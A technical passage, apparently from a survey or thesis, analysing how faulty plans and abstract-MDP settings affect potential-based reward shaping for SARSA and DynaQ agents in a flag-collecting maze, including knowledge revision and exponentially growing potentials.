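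## What happens when the plan is wrong

In the comparisons so far, the planner had a correct map. In practice, a person supplies the facts about doorways, flags and goals, and some may be wrong or missing. In 2008, Grześ and Kudenko tested four kinds of error with SARSA and DynaQ. Grześ repeated the tests in 2010 with SARSA, under pessimistic and optimistic exploration.

| Error | The plan | The maze |
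|---|---|---|
| Unknown short cut | The usual 17 actions | Has an extra doorway between rooms E and B |
| Impossible transition | Goes from room E straight to room B | Has no such doorway |
| Missing goal condition | Collects five flags and ignores flag B | Has all six flags |
| Poor order | Collects the flags in the order B, A, C, E, F, D | Has one large hall instead of halls A and B |

In 2008, Grzes and Kudenko printed a graph only for the short cut and described the other results in a few sentences, without numbers.

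### A short cut the planner does not know

After taking flags C, E and F, the agent is in room E at step 6 of the plan. The plan then goes back through room C and hall B, reaching room B at step 9. The extra doorway leads straight from room E into room B, where the agent's abstract state is "in room B, flags C, E and F taken" whichever door it used. Going through the doorway therefore raises the potential from 6w to 9w and gives the agent a shaping reward of 0.99 × 9w − 6w = 2.91w.

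The planned route ends at the same potential but takes longer. If it takes 15 moves, its discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.99¹⁵ × 9w − 6w, or about 1.74w. So the agent has a reason to reuse the new doorway after using it once, long before any reward from the exit affects that part of the table.

This error did little harm. In the 2010 experiments, SARSA with plan-based shaping and pessimistic exploration earned more reward than the best tour that follows the plan. Under optimistic exploration, plan-based and combined shaping learned fastest and reached the best final policies.

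The test was favourable, though, because the short cut led to another plan state. Suppose the extra doorway connected room E to room A instead. The agent would arrive there with flags C, E and F, but the plan enters room A only after collecting flag B, so the potential would stay at 6w. Fetching flag A and then flag B would save one abstract action, but the agent would rejoin the plan only on its way back to hall A, at step 15, and would receive no positive shaping reward until then.

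Some later methods do not reward shortcuts. In *Learning from Less* (2025), a symbolic planner called Dylan gives an agent extra rewards for following its plan, but none if the agent skips a step or acts out of order. Under that rule, going directly from room E to room B would earn no extra reward.

### A doorway that does not exist

The second test uses the false doorway between rooms E and B from the earlier example. The plan has 15 actions, and room B follows room E as step 7. The agent is penalized no more for leaving room E by the real route than for waiting there, and it rejoins the plan when it enters room B.

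In this case, the agent has no guidance on its way back through room C and hall B, but it can still reach every later plan state. It could also fetch flag A before flag B and rejoin the plan in hall A at step 13. Efthymiadis and colleagues wrote in 2014 that an agent receives no further guidance after a step it cannot achieve, which is too strong here.

The two accounts of this test conflict. In 2008, Grześ and Kudenko called the error "destructive" for SARSA. In 2010, Grześ reported that SARSA with plan-based shaping collected all six flags in 7 of 10 cases, presumably runs. He did not comment on the difference.

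If "destructive" meant that no run succeeded in 2008, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a difference of 0 against 7 out of 10 would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. If three runs succeeded, the figure would be about 18%. The scaling factor also changed, from 1 to 600/18, although Grześ found that it hardly mattered under pessimistic exploration. The difference might also come from the 2008 plan, whose printed list lacks the move from hall B to hall A. If the program lacked it too, the agent had two gaps to cross.

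The 2010 result is stronger evidence because it includes a count of successful runs. It suggests that the agent can often get past a single false doorway. Grześ did not report how many runs succeeded with the correct plan, so the error's effect on the success rate is unknown.

In the 2008 experiments, DynaQ still came close to the best tour, and plan-based shaping helped it more than goal-count shaping or no shaping. In the 2010 experiments with optimistic exploration, SARSA with plan-based shaping had more trouble with the false doorway than with the short cut. Combined shaping did better because the agent still gained potential for each flag it picked up while off the plan.

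### A flag the planner does not know about

In the third test, the planner has no information about flag B, so it returns a 14-step plan for the other five flags. Once the agent has taken flag B, it cannot rejoin this plan.

If the agent takes flag B from hall B at step 8, its potential stays at 8w and it receives only the usual waiting penalty. However, it misses the shaping rewards for the six remaining steps and has to find flag A, flag D and the exit without them. The entries for its new set of flags are all still at their starting values.

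None of the methods overcame this error under pessimistic exploration in the 2010 experiments. An agent may well find flag B by chance, but the reward of 600 for a full tour then has to spread back along the rest of the route, one move per run. Meanwhile, shaping keeps steering the agent along the five-flag tour. In the 2008 experiments, only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the faulty plan. Grzes and Kudenko attributed this to its simulated updates, which spread information about flag B without repeated visits.

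Under optimistic exploration, SARSA with plan-based shaping did learn to fetch flag B, but more slowly than with goal-count shaping, which treats all six flags alike. The agent without shaping learned extremely slowly but had the best policy after 100,000 episodes.

### Flags in a poor order

A plan can also be poor when all the facts behind it are correct. For the fourth test, Grzes and Kudenko merged the two halls into one, so that rooms A, B, C and D all opened onto it. This gave 24 shortest plans of 15 actions each, which a planner that ignores distances rates equally. Grzes and Kudenko picked one that crosses the maze more than necessary, visiting room B, then A, then C and E.

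Besides adding a detour, the plan makes leaving early attractive. After collecting flags B and A, the agent is much closer to room D than to room C, and it can earn 300 by taking flag D and leaving, with most of the tour still to come. Grześ found that SARSA with plan-based shaping failed to improve on this plan and also had difficulty following it. He concluded that plans should be more "linear" to avoid such situations.

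Under pessimistic exploration, only combined shaping did significantly better, and even then the agent merely came close to the best tour with the planned order. In 2008, DynaQ with combined shaping was the only learner to beat the faulty plan. Under optimistic exploration, plan-based, goal-count and combined shaping all reached the same suboptimal level of performance. Grześ explained that the plan encouraged the same kind of tour as the nearest-flag heuristic, so adding the flag count could not correct it.

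### A flag that does not exist

A false flag does more damage than a false doorway. Efthymiadis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smaller task, in which the maze contains only flag A. The planner also has the false fact that flag C is in room C, and it produces a plan with ten states:

| Step number | Robot's area | Flags taken | Can the agent reach this state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hall A | none | yes |
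| 1 | hall B | none | yes |
| 2 | room C | none | yes |
| 3 | room C | C | no |
| 4 | hall B | C | no |
| 5 | hall A | C | no |
| 6 | room A | C | no |
| 7 | room A | A, C | no |
| 8 | hall A | A, C | no |
| 9 | room D | A, C | no |

Once the plan adds the fact taken(flagC), STRIPS never deletes it, so every plan state from step 3 onwards contains it. The program looks for an exact match between the agent's abstract state and a plan state. An agent in room A with flag A has done what it should, but its state matches no plan state, because the corresponding plan state also contains taken(flagC). This one false fact therefore makes seven of the ten plan states unreachable.

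As calculated earlier, w is about 11.1 for this plan, so the potential reaches its maximum of 22.2 in room C. The correct route goes into room A, back to hall A and on to room D. It earns no positive shaping reward because every state after the start is off the plan.

The plan also makes it hard to leave room C. An agent can leave the plan without a penalty only by entering off-plan states, but hall B and hall A without flags are lower-numbered plan states. Going back to hall B gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 11.1 − 22.2 = −11.2, and going on to hall A gives another −11.1. A move inside room C gives only −0.22. With the false doorway, in contrast, the agent turns back with three new flags, so it returns through off-plan states and gets no extra penalty.

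The harm a false flag does depends on its place in the plan. *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning* (Efthymiadis, 2014) gives an example with a false flag in hall A, where the agent starts. Taking that flag is the first step of the plan, so the potential never rises above 0 and the agent learns as if it had no shaping. If the false flag were in room D and came last in the plan, only the final state would be out of reach.

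### Correcting the facts during learning

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013) proposed in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping* that the agent use its own experience to correct the planner's facts. They called this knowledge revision, after belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs while keeping it consistent. Efthymiadis and colleagues described the procedure for false flags in detail in 2016.

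The program first lists the flags that the agent should collect in the plan. At the end of every episode, it updates a confidence value for each flag. The paper defines this value as the number of episodes in which the agent found the flag divided by the number in which it did not. In the worked example, however, a flag that the agent found in its only episode has a value of 1, but the definition would require dividing by zero. The program probably used the share of all episodes in which the agent found the flag instead.

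If a flag's value falls below 0.3, the program marks the flag for verification. In the ten-state example, the value for flag C is 0 after the first episode. The agent continues to learn as usual until it next enters room C, where it begins a depth-first search for the flag:

1. The agent tries an action it has not yet tried in its current cell, and the program records the cell it reaches.
2. If it has tried every action in a cell, or has stepped out of the room, the program moves it to the most recent cell that still has an untried action.
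3. If it finds the flag, the search ends and the program resets the confidence value.
4. If no untried actions remain, the program marks the flag for revision.

The agent searches through actions instead of cells because it does not know in advance where an action will take it. In a 6-by-6-cell room with four directions, it has to try up to 144 actions. Every action and jump counts as a time step, which keeps the comparison with other agents fair. The program does not update Q-values during the search, so that random search moves don't affect the policy.

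When the episode ends, the program deletes flag-in(flagC, roomC) from the planner's facts. Deleting this one fact is enough here because no other fact depends on it. The program must also remove taken(flagC) from the goal, or the planner would find no plan. The planner then returns a four-step plan through room A to room D, w rises to 25, and the agent now receives a shaping reward at each step of the correct route.

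The new plan changes the potentials, which the 2012 theorem on changing potentials allows. The Q-values learned under the old plan presumably stay in the table, so the agent still has to unlearn its preference for room C.

Flags missing from the plan are easier to handle. In the 2013 version, the program compares the flags the agent has collected with those in the plan. If the agent has picked up an extra one, the program adds it to the planner's facts and requests a new plan. It doesn't need to search, since the agent has already found the flag. This addresses the missing goal condition that SARSA could not overcome in 2010, although the agent still has to come across the flag by chance first.

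### How well the corrections worked

In the 2016 tests, Efthymiadis and colleagues used plans with one, two or three false flags and ran each experiment ten times for 50,000 episodes. The agents had starting values of 0 and a constant ε of 0.1. Two agents had the same faulty plan, but only one of them could revise its facts. A third had the correct plan.

The agent without revision never overcame the faulty plan, while the agent with revision performed poorly for a few hundred episodes and then matched the agent with the correct plan. Further tests with up to eight false flags gave similar results. The graphs stop at 5,000 episodes because the agents' behaviour did not change significantly after that.

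In his thesis, Efthymiadis repeated the experiments with 30 runs each and added an agent without shaping. He also saved every new plan, which shows when the corrections happened:

| Error in the plan | First corrections | All facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | around episode 50 | by episode 400 |
| Missing flags | around episode 100 | by episode 600 |

These dates do not quite match the 2016 paper, in which verification starts only after a few hundred episodes. The agent sometimes failed to find all the missing flags, but Efthymiadis counts only 450 such failures in 50,000 "experiments", by which he probably means episodes.

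In Efthymiadis's tests, the agent without shaping did worse than all the others, including the one that kept its faulty plan. The 2013 and 2016 papers had warned that a faulty plan could be worse than no plan. The result applies to pessimistic exploration in this maze, where an agent without shaping rarely gets beyond one flag. It does not contradict the 2010 result for the missing flag, where the unshaped agent explored optimistically and ended with the best policy.

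As tested, knowledge revision needs a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier cell during the search, which is impossible with a real robot. It also requires that nothing outside the agent's control change the maze. Moves in the flag maze always have the same result, so an exhaustive search can never lead the program to delete a real flag. If moves sometimes failed, the agent would have to try each action several times before concluding that a flag was missing.

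The search also becomes impractical in large tasks. Efthymiadis suggests it might be better to leave it out there and accept that the program will sometimes delete correct facts. For a physical robot, Efthymiadis and colleagues propose a search guided by its sensors, such as one that checks places its camera cannot see directly.

The work also covers few kinds of error. The 2016 paper covers only false flags, while the 2013 paper and the thesis also cover missing flags. Efthymiadis expects the same techniques to work for false or missing doorways but did not test this in the flag maze. The method cannot detect a plan whose steps are in a poor order, because the agent can still achieve every step and no fact is wrong.

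Other researchers have tried to get useful guidance from a faulty model without correcting it first. *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity* (2022) formalizes how an imprecise or incomplete STRIPS model relates to the real task and describes how to extract subgoals from the model and turn them into rewards. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) returned to faulty plans in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, which covers tasks with long action sequences. Abstract-MDP shaping needed no revision for false flags because it also assigns values to states that a single plan leaves out.

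### Why the guarantee does not prevent these failures

Shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the plan is full of false flags. The guarantee doesn't cover the speed of learning, so an agent can still fail for 50,000 episodes. Efthymiadis notes that his agents would all reach the same optimal policy if they could train forever. For SARSA, this requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state while gradually reducing its random choices to zero. His agents kept ε at 0.1, so they would instead approach the best policy for an agent that makes a tenth of its choices at random.

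Room C in the ten-state plan delays the agent in the same way as room E does when off-plan states have a potential of zero. If the agent stays forever, its waiting penalties add up to 22.2, which equals the potential it loses by returning to hall A, so the reward of 100 at the exit makes leaving the better choice.

Early in learning, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no eligibility traces, the first step out of room C lowers the estimated value of that move by 1.12, while bumping into a wall lowers the estimate for that action by only 0.022. The agent has to try each of the other actions in the doorway cell about 50 times before stepping out looks equally good again. If it leaves by a random choice, it is likely to go straight back, because returning from hall B gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 22.2 − 11.1 = 10.9.

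The episode lengths in Efthymiadis's thesis fit this explanation. The axes of his graphs reach 45,000 steps per episode for two false flags and 70,000 for three, but only 2,500 for missing flags, where the agent can follow the faulty plan to its end.

The 2010 missing-flag test may have had another problem, because Grześ's agents probably kept their potential at the exit. As explained earlier, the five-flag tour could then rank above a six-flag tour that leaves the plan at step 8, so even a perfect learner could prefer five flags.

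The optimistic agent still learned to fetch flag B, possibly because of the `Max` array. If the agent follows the plan to step 12 and only then fetches flag B, it reaches the exit with a potential of 12w. The array keeps this value for later six-flag tours. Those tours are then worth 600 + 12w, or 1,000, before deductions for moves, while the five-flag tour is worth 500 + 14w, or 967.

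## One path or a value for every state: the comparison with abstract-MDP shaping

A plan describes only one route, so one false flag can leave a plan-based agent without guidance for most of its tour. Abstract-MDP shaping gives a value to each of the flag maze's 448 abstract states, so the agent has guidance wherever it goes. But it did worse than plan-based shaping in the original experiments with SARSA. In later experiments at York, the two methods did about equally well, so the first result probably depended on how Grześ and Kudenko set up the abstract MDP.

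### Too many good routes

Grzes and Kudenko attributed the poor result to the number of attractive routes. A plan's potential rises along one path, while the values of the abstract MDP rise along every shortest path to the goal, from any state. A single shortest plan passes through 18 abstract states, and the 16 shortest plans together cover 74. SARSA keeps separate table entries for each set of flags, so what it learns on a tour that begins with flag A helps little on a tour that begins with flag C. An agent that keeps changing its route therefore learns each one slowly.

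The short route with flag D gives its reward much sooner. Grzes and Kudenko saw signs of this indecision in the visit counts and the number of moves the agent made per episode.

They proposed extracting a single path from the abstract MDP. The program would start in hall A, repeatedly move to the neighbouring abstract state with the highest value, and number the states along the way. It would treat all other states as off the plan.

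In the flag maze, shaping with the best path from the abstract MDP would reproduce plan-based shaping, because that path passes through the same abstract states as the STRIPS plan. A test would be informative only where the two paths can differ, for example because some abstract actions carry larger penalties than others. Grześ repeated the proposal in 2010, but neither he nor Efthymiadis reported such a test. Extracting a path would also discard the guidance that the abstract MDP provides in states off that path.

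### The discount factor of the abstract MDP

The settings in Grześ's thesis suggest a second explanation, which the York papers do not discuss. It concerns the discount factor used to solve the abstract MDP, written g here to distinguish it from the learner's own γ. If only the goal gives a reward, a state one abstract action further from the goal has g times the value. An agent that moves from such a state to the better state z′ receives a shaping reward of

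γV(z′) − gV(z′) = (γ − g)V(z′)

An ordinary move, which leaves the abstract state unchanged, incurs a penalty of (1 − γ)V(z). Grześ used g = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, so this penalty and the reward for a correct doorway are each about 1% of the state's value. In hall A, the penalty for an ordinary move is therefore about as large as the reward for the first correct doorway.

Most moves are ordinary. The best tour has 17 abstract actions but takes about 65 moves. If the agent keeps its potential at the exit, as it probably did in these experiments, the shaping rewards for the whole tour add up to

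0.99⁶⁵ × 100 − 70.9 = −18.9

Plan-based shaping with w = 1 gives 0.99⁶⁵ × 17 − 0 = 8.8 for the same tour. With abstract-MDP shaping, the agent loses reward overall on the best tour until it collects the reward at the exit.

A lower g changes this. The table gives the shaping rewards for a goal value of 100, w = 1 and γ = 0.99:

| Discount factor g | Potential at the start | First correct doorway | Ordinary move in hall A | Whole tour |
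|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 84.3 | 0.00 | −0.84 | −32.3 |
| 0.98 | 70.9 | 0.72 | −0.71 | −18.9 |
| 0.9 | 16.7 | 1.67 | −0.17 | 35.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.53 | −0.02 | 49.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 52.0 |

The total is positive for any g below about 0.962. But if g is very low, almost all of the reward comes in the last few steps, and the agent has no guidance at the start.

Efthymiadis later tested four of these values in the flag maze (0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1) and found that the choice could "make or break" the shaping. The agent with 0.9 did significantly better than the others. He explained that the potentials differed too little with 0.1, and so much with 0.99 that the agent could not separate the shaping rewards from the environment's reward. His explanation for 0.99 is doubtful, because the potentials of neighbouring states differ by only 1% when g is 0.99. A likelier reason is that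 progress then brings no shaping reward, while every ordinary move brings a negative one.

This test is the best evidence that the number of routes was not the only problem, because the results differed greatly between these discount factors even though the values rise along the same routes with each of them.

### The scale of the potentials

The factor w = 600/18 may have made the problem worse in 2010. If Grześ applied it to the unmodified abstract values, the potentials along the best path ran from about 2,360 to 3,330, and an ordinary move brought a penalty of between 24 and 33. In that case, the agent started with extremely optimistic estimates, but Grześ gave it only a tenth of the episodes he allowed for optimistic exploration.

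With potentials this large, the potential at the exit also matters. Suppose the short route with one flag takes 15 moves and the full tour takes 65. If the agent keeps its potential when it leaves, the total discounted rewards are:

| Shaping | Short route, one flag | Full tour, six flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 315 |
| Plan-based, w = 600/18 | 87 | 610 |
| Abstract-MDP, w = 1 | 77 | 296 |
| Abstract-MDP, w = 600/18 | −244 | −315 |

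In the last row, the short route is the better policy. Even an agent that learned perfectly would leave with one flag, because leaving early avoids dozens of moves that lower its return. The difference is small, and the full tour would be the better policy if it took no more than 46 extra moves. Setting the terminal potential to zero would restore the correct order whatever the length.

The large scale can't be the whole explanation, because abstract-MDP shaping also lost in the 2008 paper's experiments, and the formulas in that paper contain no scaling factor. With w = 1, the full tour remains clearly better than the short route. The discount factor still has an effect, because changing w does not turn a loss over the tour into a gain. But the 2008 paper does not give the discount factor or the goal reward, only the aim that neighbouring values should differ by one.

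A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Subtracting 70.9 from every non-terminal potential, a constant shift of the kind Müller and Kudenko proposed in 2025, would reduce the starting state's potential to 0. The agent would then get a shaping reward of 0 for ordinary moves in hall A and 1.43 for going through the first correct doorway, but the potentials would still rise along the same routes. If the agent still settled on the short route, the number of routes would be the more likely cause.

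### The later comparisons

Efthymiadis and Kudenko returned to the question in *A comparison of plan-based and abstract MDP reward shaping* (2014), and Efthymiadis's 2014 thesis includes material from their joint work. Efthymiadis and colleagues also published a two-page summary in 2014 and a full paper in 2015. The experiments in the thesis and the 2015 paper used SARSA with eligibility traces, ε = 0.3, and 30 runs of 50,000 episodes. Every run had a different set of randomly chosen errors.

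| Errors in the knowledge | Plan-based, no revision | Abstract-MDP, no revision | Abstract-MDP with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 false flags | Clearly worse | As good as with correct facts | Much the same as without revision |
| 1 to 3 missing flags | Worse | Worse | Similar to plan-based with revision |
| Mixture, including false doorways and misplaced flags | Not tested | Worse | Similar to correct facts |

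The researchers left plan-based shaping out of the last test because its revision method cannot handle all of these errors efficiently. In some of these runs, every fact the agent received was wrong.

None of the graphs includes a plan-based agent that started with the correct plan. The closest substitute is the agent that corrected its plan. In Efthymiadis's earlier tests, such agents had all their facts right by episode 600 at the latest, so they should have been following a correct plan for most of a run. Abstract-MDP shaping reached a similar reward to the plan-correcting agent.

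This contradicts the 2008 ranking but doesn't show why the ranking changed. Efthymiadis set the parameters using his discount test, where 0.9 performed best. He also used eligibility traces and five times as many episodes as in the 2010 runs with pessimistic exploration. Any of these changes might have helped the agent avoid the short route. The evidence indicates only that abstract-MDP shaping can fail badly when its parameters are poorly chosen, and that it does not lose to plan-based shaping in general.

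The scaling factor w may have changed as well. In his two-agent experiments, Efthymiadis set w to the maximum reward divided by the number of abstract states. In a maze with 448 abstract states and a top reward of 600, that gives about 1.3 instead of 33. He doesn't give w for the single-agent experiments.

### Why false flags do less harm

Efthymiadis and colleagues attribute abstract-MDP shaping's tolerance for false flags to the many paths to the goal, since the abstract MDP has a value for every state the agent may be in.

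Efthymiadis illustrates this with a maze that contains only flags A and D, while the agent's knowledge also includes a flag G in room A. The right route is to take flag A, return to hall A, enter room D and take flag D. The six-action plan includes flag G, so the agent can reach only its first two steps. The table below compares the shaping rewards on the right route for γ = 0.99. Each plan step is worth 10, for a maximum potential of 60, as in Efthymiadis's example.

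| Move | Plan-based | Values printed in the thesis | Values recalculated with g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter room A | 9.90 | 3.66 | 3.19 |
| Take flag A | 9.80 | 3.62 | 3.54 |
| Return to hall A | −0.20 | 4.57 | −4.29 |
| Enter room D | −0.20 | 2.54 | −3.86 |
| Take flag D | −0.20 | 8.45 | 3.19 |

With the printed values, the agent earns a reward at every step. But value iteration could not have produced these values, which include 38 for room A with flag A and 48 for the same room with flags A and G. The agent supposedly needs only one action to get from the first state to the second, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the first value would have to be at least 43. The last column gives the values that follow from the false facts. With those values, the agent incurs a penalty for leaving room A without the false flag and another for entering room D too early.

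An abstract MDP with false facts therefore gives some wrong guidance, but it does less harm in the full maze than a plan does because its errors stay local. The value of an abstract state depends on the number of flags still to take plus the number of doorways still to cross. Taking a real flag always reduces this total by one, and so does entering any room other than D that still contains a flag. A false flag in room A turns the reward for leaving that room into a penalty and makes entering room D at the end of the tour look premature, but it doesn't affect the rewards for fetching flags B, C, E and F. A plan, by contrast, provides no guidance after the false flag, even for flags whose locations are correct.

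The same reasoning applies to a false doorway between rooms E and B. An agent that goes back to room C receives one undeserved penalty, because it appears to be moving away from room B. From there, the values lead it correctly through hall B. In Grześ's optimistic experiments, abstract-MDP shaping caused long, unstable episodes at first, but the agent then improved steadily. Plan-based shaping performed worse with this error.

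Missing flags cause more trouble for abstract-MDP shaping than for plan-based shaping. If the abstract MDP leaves out flag B, it treats room B as a dead end, and the agent receives a penalty for entering. The optimistic agent with abstract-MDP shaping quickly learned to collect the other five flags but never learned to fetch flag B, which the agent with plan-based shaping did learn to do.

Grześ also found that an unknown short cut between rooms E and B caused more trouble for abstract-MDP shaping than for plan-based shaping, although the agent still learned a slightly better tour than its facts allowed. He argued that finding the short cut earns a reward under plan-based shaping, while the abstract MDP is left with an entirely wrong policy. But with his settings, abstract-MDP shaping also rewards the short cut, because the value rises from 80 in room E to 85 in room B, compared with a rise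 from 6 to 9 in the plan. It is therefore unclear why the short cut caused more trouble for abstract-MDP shaping.

### Revising the abstract MDP

When the facts are incomplete, the agent can improve the abstract MDP from experience. In the method of Efthymiadis and colleagues, every transition between two abstract states has a probability P, which starts at 1. The agent records the transitions it makes during an episode, and at the end the program does the following:

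- It adds any transition that the abstract MDP lacked, with P = 1.
- For each transition the agent made, it raises P by α(1 − P).
- For each transition the agent did not make, it lowers P by αP.
- It solves the abstract MDP again and uses the new values as potentials.

Transitions that involve a false flag never occur, so their probabilities shrink towards zero and the values that depend on them fall. Unlike plan revision, this method needs no exhaustive search of a room and no simulator that moves the agent back to earlier cells, so it can work while the agent learns in a real environment. The 2012 theorem covers the changing potentials, as it does for plan revision.

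However, the update has the weakness that it lowers P for every transition the agent did not make, even those it never tried. The abstract MDP of the flag maze has 960 transitions, and a perfect tour uses 17 of them. With α = 0.1, P for a real doorway drops below 0.1 after the agent ignores it for 22 episodes. In the long run, P approximates how often the agent uses a transition rather than how likely the transition is to succeed. Revision could thus gradually turn a value function with many good routes into one that favours the agent's usual route.

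Efthymiadis acknowledges that the agent might discard correct facts this way, but says this never happened to a harmful extent in his experiments. When he extracted the final abstract MDPs, most of their values were close to the correct ones. That is hard to reconcile with the update formula if the agents had settled on one tour, and he doesn't report how he measured the similarity.

He and Kudenko also tested the method on a problem supplied by the defence company QinetiQ. A small drone searches a building for a villain, moving one cell at a time through rooms of 20 by 20 cells and corridors five cells wide. It earns 1,000 for finding the villain and loses 50 if an enemy catches it, which ends the episode. Each building has one safe route. Elsewhere, the probability of detection is 0.4 to 0.6 in rooms and 0.7 to 0.9 in corridors.

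The incorrect knowledge given to agents contained two to five errors about rooms, connections, detection probabilities or the villain's location. In all four buildings, the agent that revised its knowledge soon performed about as well as the one with correct knowledge. Without revision, the agent usually needed around 1,000 episodes to find the best policy, but in one building it did not start to improve until after episode 4,000. The agent without shaping did not reach a good policy within the 3,000 or so episodes shown. All agents performed equally well after episode 15,000.

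The researchers left out a plan-based agent because STRIPS cannot express detection probabilities and plan revision would keep deleting and restoring the same facts. The experiment therefore shows that abstract MDPs can be revised usefully under uncertainty, but not that they beat a fixed plan, which a person who knew the safe route could still write.

### Action costs and the number of states

An abstract MDP can also penalize some abstract actions more than others. Grzes and Kudenko regarded this as its main advantage over STRIPS. If crossing a large hall takes 15 moves and crossing a small one takes 4, the abstract MDP can penalize the longer crossing more and give the shorter tour a higher value.

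They didn't use this advantage in their comparison. Their abstract MDP treated all actions alike, so it had no more information about distances than the planner did. Grześ noted that a learner usually doesn't know the costs of abstract actions in advance, since they depend on the low-level moves it has yet to learn. The learning phase in Marthi's original method could supply these costs but needs extra experience. Abstract-MDP shaping is also missing from Grześ's graphs for the test with the poorly ordered plan, where knowledge of distances would have helped most.

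The cost of this flexibility is that value iteration, as the York researchers used it, needs a list of all the abstract states. With seven areas and n flags there are 7 × 2ⁿ of them:

| Flags | Abstract states | Actions in a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 448 | 17 |
| 12 | 28,672 | 23 |
| 20 | 7,340,032 | 31 |

The last column assumes that the flags are in the same rooms as before. Each additional flag doubles the number of states in the abstract MDP but adds only one action to the plan. A symbolic planner does not need to list every state, although it may still have to search through many of them to find a plan.

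Efthymiadis ran into this limit when some of his abstract MDPs, which had more than 100,000 states, took over five minutes to solve. The slowest took 17 minutes. This is acceptable if the program solves the abstract MDP only once, before learning starts. Solving the slowest one from scratch after each of 50,000 episodes would take about 590 days. Revision in large tasks would need to take less time, for example by starting from the previous solution or updating less often.

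Efthymiadis also considered plan-based shaping much easier to set up, because he had to find suitable parameters for the abstract MDP by experiment. The formula for the shaping reward narrows this search, since g must be below γ for progress to produce a positive shaping reward, and lower still if an abstract action takes many moves.

### Newer uses of abstract values

Later researchers have mostly built on abstract MDPs by reducing the work of designing them. In *Using Uniform State Abstractions For Reward Shaping With Reinforcement Learning*, Burden and Kudenko (2018) generated the abstract states automatically because having an expert encode the knowledge is expensive. Their abstract MDPs compared well with hand-made ones in variants of the flag maze.

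*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) uses a series of increasingly detailed models. The solution of each model supplies the shaping potential for learning in the next. A designer can therefore start with a very small abstract MDP and work towards the real task through intermediate models.

In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues account for how long abstract actions take. Their abstract MDP consists of subgoals and of options, which are learned ways of getting from one subgoal to another. For each option, the agent learns the expected reward and a discounted probability of arriving, which is lower the longer the journey takes. Value iteration uses these learned discounts, so the designer does not have to guess one value of g for every action. The program passes the resulting values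 down to the low-level states as potentials.

Lo and colleagues list as limitations the resources needed to learn these models and the difficulty of finding good subgoals. They also found shaping less helpful for algorithms that learn from whole sequences of moves, such as REINFORCE and PPO. This is plausible because most of the shaping rewards cancel when the algorithm adds up the rewards over a long sequence.

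Other methods do without a separate abstract model. In a review of potentials derived from value functions, Bahrpeyma describes a 2010 method by Grześ and Kudenko that learns values for the abstract states during training. The review also describes a 2025 method by Adamczyk and colleagues that uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential. Neither method needs a potential specified in advance, but both create a feedback loop, since the agent's experience under shaping determines the next shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential less often than the value estimates, or computing it from a slowly changing copy of the value network, but presents these as ideas, not established solutions. A potential from a STRIPS plan avoids this loop because the planner computes it from facts that do not depend on the agent's estimates.

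## Long plans and potentials that grow exponentially

A correct plan for the flag maze has 17 steps. Evenly spaced potentials encourage an agent less and less as a plan goes on, which makes them a poor choice for long plans. Müller and colleagues showed this in 2023 and proposed potentials that grow exponentially instead.

### Why even spacing works less well late in a plan

A move from plan step k to step k + 1 raises an evenly spaced potential from wk to w(k + 1), so the shaping reward is

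γw(k + 1) − wk = w[γ − (1 − γ)k]

This is positive only while k is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99, whatever the value of w. A higher γ would raise the limit, but γ is part of the task, and changing it can change which policy is best.

The trouble starts well before step 99, because the agent also pays waiting penalties between steps. Suppose it advances from a state with potential Φ to one with potential Φ′ and then makes n idle moves, meaning moves that complete no further step. The shaping rewards add up to

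γΦ′ − Φ + (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)(γ − 1)Φ′ = γⁿ⁺¹Φ′ − Φ

This total is zero when γⁿ⁺¹ equals Φ/Φ′, which gives

n = log_γ(Φ/Φ′) − 1

After n idle moves, the penalties have cancelled the reward for the advance. With evenly spaced potentials, w drops out of the ratio, so n depends only on γ and the step number. For γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Advance | Idle moves that cancel the reward |
|---|---|
| Step 0 to 1 | no number is enough |
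| Step 1 to 2 | 68 |
| Step 4 to 5 | 21 |
| Step 8 to 9 | 11 |
| Step 16 to 17 | 5 |
| Step 49 to 50 | 1 |
| Step 99 to 100 | 0 |

On the best tour of the flag maze, the plan steps are about four moves apart, so an agent that knows the way still gains from each step. An agent that enters room D and is still looking for the flag about five moves later has lost the reward it got for entering.

Advancing can be better than staying behind even when the total is negative. With w = 1, an agent that advances from step 16 to 17 and then makes 20 idle moves collects −2.2, while one that spends all 21 moves at step 16 collects −3.0. But early in learning, if the estimates for untried actions start at 0, an action that led to −2.2 looks worse than all of them, and the agent avoids it for a while.

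### Multiplying the potential at every step

Since n depends only on the ratio of the two potentials, it stays the same throughout the plan if each step multiplies the potential by the same number. Müller and colleagues therefore give a non-terminal state at step k the potential

Φ(s) = G × bᵏ / bᴸ

where G is the reward at the goal, L is the number of steps in the plan and b is a constant above 1. (It has nothing to do with the reward shift b discussed earlier.) Dividing by bᴸ keeps the potential from exceeding the goal reward. Terminal states have a potential of zero.

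Progress now earns a positive shaping reward if γbᵏ⁺¹ is greater than bᵏ, or

b > 1/γ

For γ = 0.99, this means that b must be above about 1.0101, however long the plan is. The number of idle moves that cancel the reward becomes

n = log_γ(1/b) − 1

Müller and colleagues used b = 32, which gives about 344 idle moves after every step.

If only the goal gives a reward, the values of an abstract MDP with discount factor g match an exponential potential with b = 1/g along a plan. The condition b > 1/γ is then equivalent to g < γ. A base of 32 corresponds to g ≈ 0.03, far below the values that Grześ and Efthymiadis found useful.

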